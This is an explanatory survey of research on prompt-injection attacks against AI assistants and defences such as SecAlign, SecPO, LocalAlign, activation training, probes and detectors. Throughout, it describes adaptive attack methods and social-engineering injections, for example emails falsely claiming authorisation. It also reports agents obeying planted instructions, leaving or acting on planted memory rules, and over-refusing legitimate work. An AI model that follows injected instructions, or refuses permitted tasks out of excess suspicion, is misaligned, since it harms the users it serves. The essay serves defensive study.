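These attackers had advantages that the stranger lacks. They could use as much computing time as they wanted, and the search attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. The stranger learns at most whether the bank exchange arrived in his inbox. But he might not need much more. The competition's participants often had limited information about the system, and the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time even though it used no information about how MELON worked.

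The study also doesn't measure the resources each successful attack required. Nasr and colleagues left this out because they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. A company that only wants to make attacks too expensive for ordinary criminals might reasonably disagree.

Three of the 12 defences trained the model on attacks, but the attacks were prepared in advance or fairly weak. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early work on images, where training against fixed changes also failed. In their view, the only training that has produced meaningful robustness optimises the attacks inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did, and it protects only against the kinds of attack it covers. Mądry's network has lost less than two percentage points to years of stronger attacks, which supports their view, though only for image classifiers.

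### When the attacker settles on one trick

Developers of language models could also let an attacker adapt during training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attacker earned a reward when the agent completed both the planted task and the user's task. They then rewrote the successful attacks as examples of safe behaviour, added them to a collection of static attacks, and retrained the agent on the combined set.

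The attacker ended up relying mostly on two templates. Once it found a way of presenting the planted task that worked, its training made similar texts more likely and discouraged new approaches that didn't succeed immediately. Attacks from one family left out of training succeeded 30.7% of the time against the retrained agent, up from 25.7% against the original.

The other figures from the same experiment are kinder to training:

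| Measure | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of held-out static attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Some resistance did carry over to unfamiliar attacks. However, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, and an agent that does less will also obey fewer attackers. This was a pilot study on one small model. As He and colleagues describe it, the attacker's texts became training data afterward, so it isn't clear that the attacker was ever run against the retrained agent. If it wasn't, the experiment is a weaker test of in-loop training than it appears.

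Their own method, RETA, rewards the attacker for variety. A second language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the system keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far. The attacker gets a larger reward for an injection that the dictionary explains poorly. To test whether this helps, the researchers split the attacker's training into five phases and trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each. Without the variety reward, the success rate of a held-out attack against these agents rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Most of that drop reflects the high success rate in the first phase, since the final rates with and without the reward differ by only five points.

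RETA also trains the agent to reason, before each tool call, about whether the action follows from the user's request. The adaptive search succeeded in 17.5% of cases against agents trained only on the varied attacks, compared with 7.5% against agents trained with the full method. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.92% against RETA, 12.5% against Meta SecAlign and 32.1% against the undefended agent.

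Those averages come from 40 cases per attack, so 2.92% means seven successes in 240 attempts. The 12.5% for Meta SecAlign also calls for caution, because Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. The two studies used different models, but He and colleagues probably used weaker attackers. Those attackers hijacked the undefended agent in only a third of cases, even though the cases had been selected as ones in which it was already vulnerable.

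RETA's check requires each action to follow from the user's request alone, regardless of any instructions in the data. As He and colleagues found, the agent sometimes abandoned legitimate work because a detail it needed came from an untrusted source. The email assistant could fail to act on the colleague's request for the minutes for the same reason.

### From one kind of attack to another

Variety in training matters most if different kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. This is easier to study in models that score text than in models that write it, because nobody has to judge whether the text is harmful. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) examines three types of scoring model: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which sort those passages by relevance; and reward models, which grade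 a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if it puts an irrelevant passage at the top of the ranking.

Some of their attacks edit the existing text. They change letters, words or tokens one step at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. Others insert something new, such as an unrelated sentence. The researchers trained models against one kind of attack and tested them against the rest. These are the success rates against rerankers:

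| Training against | Letter and word edits | Token swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Letter and word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| A combination | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

Training a reranker on letter and word edits gave it some protection against token swaps, and vice versa. The swaps still usually succeeded, but the attacker needed 106 steps on average instead of 62. Neither type of training helped against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that attack but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits.

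The percentages for edits are high partly because the attacker could test 256 candidates per step for 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues allowed this many attempts because allowing fewer made models look more robust than they were.

Reward models were an exception, because training them on inserted text also reduced the success rate of letter and word edits from 93.3% to 85.0% and raised the average number of steps from 98 to 163. So training on one kind of attack can protect against the other, but developers can't count on it. The combined training, which also included PGD, usually produced the most robust models overall and did little harm to their ordinary accuracy.

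Prompt injection is more like inserting a sentence than swapping a token. Google saw a similar difference with Gemini 2.5, which became almost immune to attacks using meaningless tokens, while attacks in fluent text still succeeded nearly every time in the calendar test. Tamber's figures can't be applied directly to an assistant, though, because scoring models don't follow instructions and most of the inserted sentences were simply irrelevant.

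The goal is even clearer in Go, where a program either wins or loses. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player, but researchers had found strange strategies that reliably beat one of them, KataGo. The best known leads KataGo to build a ring of stones and then fail to detect that the ring is in danger. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-built positions showing the trap, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

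This result is discouraging for in-loop training. The defenders knew exactly what counted as losing, had a program with superhuman skill, and trained it against new attackers, but the training still didn't cover all the variations of a trap they already knew about. More rounds or more varied adversaries might have covered the rest. The email assistant, however, has to handle far more possible messages, and success and failure are harder to define.

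### Attackers with other goals

The attacks used to train StruQ and SecAlign were unrelated to the user's task, which may have made them too easy to reject. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, give the example of a user who asks whether a forecast is for sunny weather and permits only "true" or "false" as an answer. The correct answer is "True". A planted multiplication problem would make the model answer "98", which it can learn to avoid just because it looks wrong. If the attacker wants the answer "False" instead, the model can't reject it this way, because "False" is a permitted answer.

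Gong and colleagues' method, LocalAlign, trains on wrong answers that resemble the right one. It starts with a model that already has SecAlign-style training. A language model then reads the user's request, the data and the correct answer, and writes an instruction that fits the same kind of task and data but leads to a different answer. Writing the instruction takes a single step. Gong and colleagues estimate that running a full GCG search on every example would have taken about 32,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.5 hours on two processors for ordinary fine-tuning.

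LocalAlign uses SecAlign's loss, but adjusts the number β for each example. It first measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer y_c to the attacker's answer y_a on the attacked input x:

m = log π_θ(y_c | x) − log π_θ(y_a | x)

A small m means that the model finds the two answers almost equally plausible. The method then sets

β = β₀ · exp(λ · tanh((μ − m) / s))

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of m over the current batch of examples, and λ controls the strength of the adjustment. Examples with a small m get a larger β, so they have more influence on the training. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, which prevents a single unusual example from dominating.

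The researchers tested the trained model on tasks and attacker goals that differed from those in training. They took hand-written attacks and added an imitation of the markers that separate instructions from data, which they optimised to get around the defence. The figures below are the share of test cases in which the attack worked.

| Model and test | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
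| Llama 3.1, questions over several documents | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1, questions over long papers | 87.0% | 56.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1, agents with tools | 73.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, agents with tools | 80.0% | 68.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3, general knowledge | 99.7% | 89.4% | 9.1% |

LocalAlign did better in every row, and a further experiment suggests that the similar wrong answers in its training data are the reason. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with the ordinary SecAlign data, the success rate of unadapted attacks on the Llama agents rose from zero to 21.5%.

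These attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence, but they don't revise each message over hundreds of attempts as Nasr's search did. An adapted version of GCG does search, and it succeeded 0.48% of the time against LocalAlign and 2.40% against Meta SecAlign. That test used tasks similar to the training data, so it is weaker evidence about new goals. The worst result, 23.0%, came from questions that require facts from several documents. Gong and colleagues think the planted instruction may be harder to separate from the evidence in these cases.

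The paper describes the model's usefulness as comparable to the original's, but some of the scores it reports dropped noticeably. Qwen3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, fell from 56.7% to 49.4%, and Llama's score for following instructions fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. Most of that loss was already present in Meta SecAlign.

### Matching the model's internal state

Another way to cope with unfamiliar attacks is to train the model to be in the same internal state with an attack as without one, which doesn't require specifying wrong answers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapts this method from earlier work on jailbreaks to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

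Each training example is a pair of inputs: a clean one, and a version with an injection or, for jailbreaks, a harmful request in disguise. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At each layer of the network, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. The training minimises

Σ ‖ h_θ(attacked)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t] ‖², over all layers ℓ and shared tokens t

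where h_θ is the hidden state in the model being trained and h₀ is the hidden state in a frozen copy of the original. If the difference reaches zero, the model starts its reply as if the injection weren't there. The injection does remain in the input, so later parts of the reply could still draw on it.

Shah and colleagues compared this with output-level training, which trains the model to reproduce the original model's full answer to the clean input, including the reasoning. They applied both methods to five reasoning models, using the same examples. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. Without a defence, these attackers succeeded nearly every time.

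On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one static test favoured the defence that was weaker under adaptive attack. In the static test, injections succeeded 29.6% of the time after activation training and 4.4% after output-level training. Under adaptive attack, they succeeded 37.0% of the time after activation training and 57.4% after output-level training.

The results also vary a lot between models. On Google's small Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method held up against adaptive prompt injection. On Phi-4-reasoning, output-level training resisted more attacks but made the model much worse at its ordinary tasks. Activation training did better against jailbreaks. With about 100 training pairs per model, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to near zero on three of the five models. This fits the earlier suggestion that jailbreaks are the simpler problem, because the model can answer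 them all with the same refusal.

Shah and colleagues also found that the defence against jailbreaks corresponds roughly to one direction in the model's hidden states. Adding that direction to the original model's hidden states made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model's hidden states made that model comply again. Someone who can alter the internal state of an open model could therefore probably switch off much of the defence.

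An attack success rate of 37% is still far too high for an assistant with access to someone's bank correspondence. The adaptive injection test also gave the attacker only one goal, to make the model print a fixed phrase. It therefore shows how activation training handles an attacker who adapts his wording and strategy, but not how it handles new goals.

### Searching for attacks during training

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the best published results against adaptive attackers. Its method tries to correct two faults in Meta SecAlign, the weak attacks used in training and a problem with the loss. Sizhe Chen also led the work on StruQ and SecAlign.

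SecAlign's loss compares the model in training with a saved copy of the undefended model. Both read the attacked input, so the comparison ties the new model to one that often obeys the attacker. SecPO changes only what the saved copy reads. It receives the clean input, without the injection:

−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x_attacked) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_attacked) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean)] )

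As before, y_w is the desired answer and y_l is the attacker's. The researchers want the new model to behave under attack as the saved copy behaves on clean input, so staying close to that behaviour no longer conflicts with security.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose the log-probabilities of the two answers partway through training are as follows:

| Model and input | Desired answer | Attacker's answer |
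|---|---|---|
| Saved copy, attacked input | −60 | −20 |
| Saved copy, clean input | −20 | −100 |
| Model in training, attacked input | −20 | −60 |

With β at 0.1, the number inside σ in SecAlign's loss is 0.1 × (40 + 40) = 8. The loss is 0.0003, so training on this example has practically stopped. In SecPO's loss, the number is 0.1 × (0 − 40) = −4 and the loss is 4.02, so the model keeps learning from the example until the attacker's answer is about as unlikely as it would be with no injection in the input. In a real training run on Llama 3.1, SecAlign's loss reduced the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −400, and SecPO's reduced it to about −700.

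Chen and colleagues search for stronger attacks while the model trains. For each example, a language model proposes eight injections, the current version of the defended model responds to each, and another language model scores the responses and suggests improvements. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the defended model trains on the best injection. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 processors. They saved money on the larger Qwen3.6-27B by reusing the injections they had found against Llama.

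They then attacked the models with methods not used in training. The genetic search from Nasr's study and TAP, the method that did best against Gemini, each had up to 800 attempts per task. PISmith, which trains a new attacker against each defended model, had ten attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | With searched attacks | With searched attacks and SecPO's loss |
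|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, genetic search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped. The results for Qwen also cast some doubt on the claim that attacks must be optimised during training, because Qwen trained on a fixed collection of attacks optimised against another model. With SecAlign's loss, the genetic search still succeeded on 60.9% of tasks, but with SecPO's loss Qwen did almost as well as Llama. Using strong and varied attacks may matter more than generating new ones during training, at least with a suitable loss.

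SecPO's resistance carried over to quite different settings. Its training data consisted of single requests with no tools, yet the genetic search succeeded in only 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases with SecPO, compared with 78.8% with Meta SecAlign and 81.3% with no defence. In all of these tests, the prompt also repeated the user's request. Instructions written on images never worked against the SecPO model in up to 1,600 attempts, though it was trained only on text. Of 481 static attacks with goals close to the user's task, 12.3% succeeded against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta SecAlign. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

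This is much better than anything Nasr and colleagues tested, and it answers a good part of their criticism, but it doesn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues ran the tests themselves, with Qwen's reasoning switched off. All three main attacks are much like the search used in training, in that they use a language model to write readable text. PISmith's attacker, the closest counterpart to the fresh adversaries in Go, started from a 4-billion-parameter model and trained on only 100 examples. The evaluation didn't include the attackers that laboratories such as OpenAI train for their own use, and Chen and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may defeat their model.

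The 8.8% success rate isn't negligible either, since a patient attacker got through in seven of the 80 cases. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which is a real improvement but wouldn't deter someone who hopes to empty a bank account.

Chen and colleagues examined those seven successful attacks and another 140 from a larger static test. The injections often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not suspect anything.

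SecPO also assumes that the system has already labelled all text as trusted or untrusted, and it trains the model to ignore instructions planted in the untrusted text. Chen et al. consider training a model to reliably follow requests like the colleague's but not the stranger's an open problem.

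## Does recognising manipulation make a model resist it?

To send the minutes to the colleague but not the bank exchange to the stranger, an assistant needs some way to tell the two requests apart, and the obvious candidate is an ability to recognise manipulation. That ability is easy to confuse with resistance. An assistant that reads the stranger's email can label it as manipulative, decline to act on it, and finish the work the user asked for, and it can do any one of these without the other two:

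| What the assistant does | Labels the email | Declines the request | Finishes the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that the email looks like a trick, forwards the bank exchange anyway and stops there | Yes | No | No |
| Refuses to do anything with the inbox, for no stated reason | No | Yes | No |
| Summarises all the mail and forwards the exchange without comment | No | No | Yes |

An attack success rate measures only whether the assistant declined, not why. Some reasons for declining one email won't lead the assistant to decline the attacker's next one.

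### Resisting without recognising

StruQ's training used harmless questions as attacks, so it didn't require the model to detect deceit. This is an advantage, because an assistant that takes instructions only from the user doesn't have to judge whether anyone else is honest.

A model can also resist an attack by luck. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates "principled rejection", in which an agent identifies the planted instruction as illegitimate, from "incidental bypass", in which the agent doesn't follow the instruction because it is unrelated to the current task. For example, an agent might not act on an instruction to forward an email only because its task doesn't involve forwarding email. The study's resistance figures include both. An attacker can remove the accidental protection by making the request look like part of the task, as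 many of the successful attacks on SecPO did.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at reporting them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* compares Llama 3.3 70B with a version that had Meta SecAlign's training. Both had to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and raise an alert about suspicious content. Neither model ever sent the email the attackers wanted, so the two are equally safe by attack success rate. But the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections, and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. A user of the SecAlign version would often not find out that someone was attacking her, so she wouldn't know to block the sender.

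### Recognising without resisting

The opposite failure, in which a model recognises manipulation but is still swayed by it, is more dangerous. *Under the Influence* (2026) put six leading models in three simulated environments with an adviser who sometimes tried to mislead them. All six were susceptible, even though they accurately estimated the adviser's intentions when asked. The researchers attributed this to "a naivety to trust others" rather than poor judgement of the adviser.

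Models may also fail to use a judgement unless asked for it. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), researchers asked models to rank options such as rental listings and planted an invented concept, with a snippet of text to make it seem real. The models could tell that the concept was fake when asked directly, but most almost never mentioned manipulation in their written reasoning while ranking. Only Claude Opus 4.8 flagged it consistently, in 10–32% of cases when the snippet came after the listings in the user's message and in 6–10% when it arrived as a search result, as injections usually do. These figures may understate how often the models recognised that something was wrong, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model has computed.

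Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked inside the models instead. They took the hidden state h, the list of numbers a model has computed just before it starts its reply, and trained a very simple classifier on it, called a linear probe:

z = w · h + b

The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get z. A high z indicates that the last thing the agent read contained an injection. The researchers trained probes on 8 combinations of tasks, attacks and system prompts from AgentDojo, and tested them on 16 combinations in which the tasks, attacks and system prompts were all new. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on eight open models, the largest of which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. These scores are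 slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same test data to pick the best layer of each model.

Dong and colleagues then had a language model rewrite injections until it found ones that hijacked the agent. On these attacks, the probes scored 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. The network contained the information that the agent had read an injection, but the agent obeyed the injection anyway, which they call a knowledge–action gap. In two models, the signal was present before their developers trained them to follow instructions, so the later training could have built on it but didn't do so reliably.

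"Knowledge" may be too strong a word, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses. Dong and colleagues tested possible explanations of the signal and found that the best one differed between models. Some probes tracked the model's estimate of the risk of prompt injection, while others tracked more specific cues, such as apparently malicious instructions in a tool's output.

The signal is useful in any case. Dong and colleagues built a defence that checks the probe's score before each reply and, if it is high, starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) may help explain why. It found that agents which reason before acting settle on following an injection during the reasoning rather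 than when they read it, so a warning at the start of the reasoning comes early enough to matter. The main doubt is whether the defence would hold against attackers who know of the probe. The adaptive search tried to hijack the agent but not to evade the probe, and the only attempt at evasion was a sentence asking the model not to register the attack.

An assistant may recognise a manipulative instruction and refuse to follow it, yet fail to remove it. *Bad Memory* (2026) studied agents that keep notes and rules in files between sessions, where an attacker can plant a rule. Anthropic's Opus correctly identified a planted rule favouring a certain brand as an injection and refused to follow it, but left it in the file, where later sessions would read it again. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 deleted the rule. When the planted rule instead called for an outdated software package with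 a known flaw, Opus installed it in 9 of 10 trials, probably because installing packages is a normal part of setting up a project. *Bad Memory* also cautions that a model's stated reason for refusing may be a justification it produced afterwards.

### Attacks that pose as facts

Ranking sources helps when an attack takes the form of an order, because the user's instruction outranks it. But an email can also change what the assistant should do by supplying information. Suppose the user tells her assistant to pay travel claims once the head of department has approved them, and an email arrives saying that he has approved one. The email contains no order that conflicts with hers, and whether her instruction requires or forbids the payment depends on whether the email is true. Ignoring all such emails would not work, because the assistant would then never pay any travel claims.

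*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* analyses these cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent. The stranger wants correspondence about the user's finances sent to an outside address without her consent. He can make the same transfer look appropriate by lying about just one of the five, for instance by writing that he is the bank's auditor or that she agreed to it last week.

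An automated attacker that worked on such claims succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that static attacks fooled less than 1% of the time. When one message contained several requests, permission for one also led agents, in up to 65% of cases, to grant another that the permission didn't cover. The stranger could exploit this by asking for something the user has allowed and asking for the bank exchange in the same message.

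The study also tested whether training against injections helps an assistant stay within what the user asked for. Each email invited a short reply, and half also claimed the assistant was already authorised to send it. The user had asked either for replies or for a summary only, in which case the assistant should send nothing. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claims authority | User asked for replies |
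|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| With Meta SecAlign's training | 85.1% | 88.2% | Nearly 100% |

The false claims added only three or four percentage points. Both models failed mostly at something simpler, noticing that the user had asked only for a summary, and SecAlign's training made this worse. The study suggests that the training suppressed responses to familiar attack patterns, or that it was designed for a simpler situation than one in which the system prompt permits some actions and not others. Neither explanation has been tested, and the result concerns one model.

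OpenAI wrote in a March 2026 post on agent design that the most effective attacks it sees in practice now resemble social engineering, in which fraudsters manipulate people, more than crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. It concluded that filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss these attacks, because detecting them now amounts to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context.

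The post's example is the 2025 staffing email that worked in 50% of tests. It followed up on a supposed meeting the previous Thursday and listed plausible tasks for a company restructuring, including finding an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox. It then said that the user's assistant had full authorisation to submit these details to a compliance system. In those tests, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about her process for new employees. That request was broad enough that looking up an employee's details could seem like part of the task.

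OpenAI's argument applies most strongly to a filter that receives only the email, since no wording could show whether a meeting took place on Thursday. The assistant also has the user's request and could check her calendar. Nor does it need to verify every claim. The email's most important claim was that the assistant had authorisation, and an assistant that accepts authorisation only from the user could disregard this without checking it. But that rule wouldn't help with the approved travel claim, where the user has told the assistant to act on somebody else's word.

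### Detectors and their false alarms

Detectors can still catch cruder attacks, but they are useful only if they don't also block the user's legitimate mail. Shire and Kim (2026) measured both missed attacks and false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*. The best detector they trained had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the same detector blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts that people had written about topics such as security and system prompts.

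Detectors of this kind give each prompt a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold their owner chooses. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds on three detectors, with five training runs each. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false alarms on these prompts to 10%, and the lowest average false-alarm rate they could reach was 22.6%. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help much because harmless prompts often get high scores. In one run, 32% of the harmless test prompts scored at least 0.9.

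Security vocabulary seems to cause many of the errors. A filter that only matched a list of suspicious words and phrases flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts but almost no ordinary text. Shire and Kim tried to correct the trained detectors with extra examples of harmless text that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written in the same style, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained.

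Unfamiliar material caused other failures:

- In text about programming, one detector caught only 44% of attacks.
- In legal text, the same detector caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged about 25% of harmless passages, with large differences between training runs.
- When Shire and Kim reformatted harmless security prompts, for example as JSON or with an official-looking opening, the best detector flagged 81% of them.

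These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't predict false alarms in an ordinary inbox. The best detector flagged only 1.2% of harmless ordinary prompts. Even that rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 emails were attacks, a detector with that rate would flag about 120 harmless emails along with at most 10 attacks. The tests also used only static attacks, and adaptive attacks defeated every detector that Nasr and colleagues tried.

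*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents that browse the web, trained on about 177,000 examples and against an attacker that adapts. Unlike the detectors in PIDS-Bench, WARD receives the user's request as well as the page's code and a screenshot. It first learns to identify whether a page contains an attack, where the attack is and what it aims at. It then trains on attacks that target the detector itself, such as text telling it to ignore suspicious content. In the last stage, a language model rewrites attacks to get past the current detector, with up to five attempts per example and a record of what has worked. Another model discards texts that are no longer real attacks or would look out of place. The detector then trains on the attacks that fooled it, with a reward of 1 for the right label and location, 0.5 for the right label alone, and 0 otherwise.

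WARD caught over 99% of the attacks in its own test set, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 9%. WARD also caught all the attacks in four other collections, and it raised false alarms on about 0.25% of 7,605 steps in ordinary browsing tasks. Without the second stage of training, the larger version caught as few as 17% of attacks that included a fake verdict that the page was harmless. Both versions caught all of these attacks after the second stage, although the training data had not included the fake verdicts.

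WARD also held up against attackers who adapt. When the attacker used in its training got ten attempts per example instead of five, it got past the two versions of WARD on 3.1% and 5.6% of examples. A separate set of adaptive attacks, on tasks such as answering questions and summarising, succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% against Prompt Guard. Ten attempts is few compared with the hundreds other researchers have allowed, and Cao and colleagues ran the tests themselves. Still, detectors can evidently do better than those tested in PIDS-Bench.

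However, WARD does not address OpenAI's problem. Cao and colleagues made the training data by having a language model write texts for the same pages, both with and without an attack goal. The detector can therefore learn to recognise a text that asks for something harmful. But a true email about the head of department's approval may have exactly the same wording as a false one, in which case the detector cannot tell them apart by their text.

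### The cost of teaching suspicion alone

A developer might accept some uncertainty and simply train the model to be harder to persuade. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured what this costs. They had two small language models argue about trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, some more accepting and some more stubborn, and each reply led to its own continuation of the argument. The researchers scored every reply y by

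s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over all replies that follow directly from y

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply that merely says "I disagree" scores 0 by itself, but scores 2 if it leads to two later replies with the right answer. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives, using the same kind of preference training as SecAlign. One version saw only cases in which the model should hold its ground, one saw only cases in which it should give way, and one saw equal numbers of both.

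The test asked whether a model would keep a right answer when someone argued for a wrong one, and whether it would give up a wrong answer when someone argued for the right one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
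| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist nearly destroyed its ability to accept a correction, and didn't help it keep right answers in this test. A developer could easily miss the damage, because the same training did better than balanced training on a separate test in which every argument was for a falsehood. It cut the share of false claims the model adopted from 60.8% to 15.1%, compared with 22.7% for balanced training. In some training runs, the model learned to avoid being wrong by refusing to answer questions.

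Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller model with balanced training decided when to change its mind. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the other one were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare a claim with what it already knew rather than to detect manipulation, which may be more useful. This works for trivia because the model has usually read the answer somewhere, but it can't help with facts the model has no knowledge of, such as whether the head of department approved a payment this morning.

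Later models still differ widely in this respect. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) put agents under pressure from users who were sometimes right and sometimes manipulative. Only the GPT-6 models were good at telling correction from manipulation. Citations the agent couldn't check made five models more likely to give in and four worse at telling the two apart. More forceful wording had little effect. Five models, including some that readily gave up correct answers, never broke a rule requiring them to verify something before acting. A model that is easily persuaded to abandon a fact may still be hard to persuade to take a forbidden action, so training on trivia might do little to help or harm the email assistant.

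### Phishing training for people

A field study published in 2025 suggests that the usual ways of training employees to resist deceptive emails barely work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The organisation had randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email. In the control group, the link led to an error page.

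Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than those in the control group. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, so an attacker who keeps trying would eventually fool most of the staff. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

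In earlier laboratory studies, people did better on security quizzes and at telling phishing from genuine mail after similar training. The contrast suggests that people also fail to act on what they can recognise. But the laboratory volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, whereas more than half of the training sessions at the hospital ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who started one but didn't finish, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

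The comparison with language models is seriously limited because the study measured the effect of showing busy people a web page that they could close, and that they saw only after making a mistake. A model can't skip its training, and its developers can train it on thousands of attacks and check that its behaviour has changed. The hospital's 1.7-point result therefore provides very little evidence about how much a model can learn.

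In another respect, the comparison understates how vulnerable models are. An email that fools one nurse will fail with most of her colleagues because they have different habits. Every copy of an assistant has the same weights, so an attacker who finds a message that works on one user's assistant can send it to everyone else who uses that model.

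## Who gains as models improve, the attacker or the defender?

An attacker can reuse a successful message on every copy of a model, but the developer can retrain every copy at once. Both can use language models to write attacks, which the attacker carries out and the developer trains against. Better models therefore help both, and it isn't obvious which side they help more.

The developer can read the model's written reasoning and use token probabilities to see how close a failed attack came to working. It has far more computing power than most criminals. It also has each new model first, so it can look for weaknesses before anyone else does, as OpenAI tries to do for its Atlas browser.

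But the attacker moves second, so he can study a released model for as long as it stays in use, and he needs only one message that works. He can also use the model to write his attacks. He doesn't have to practise on the user, because he can set up the same assistant with his own inbox and send the user only what worked there. Google DeepMind (2025) accepted that no model is completely immune, and aimed instead to make attacks much harder and more expensive.

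### GPT-Red

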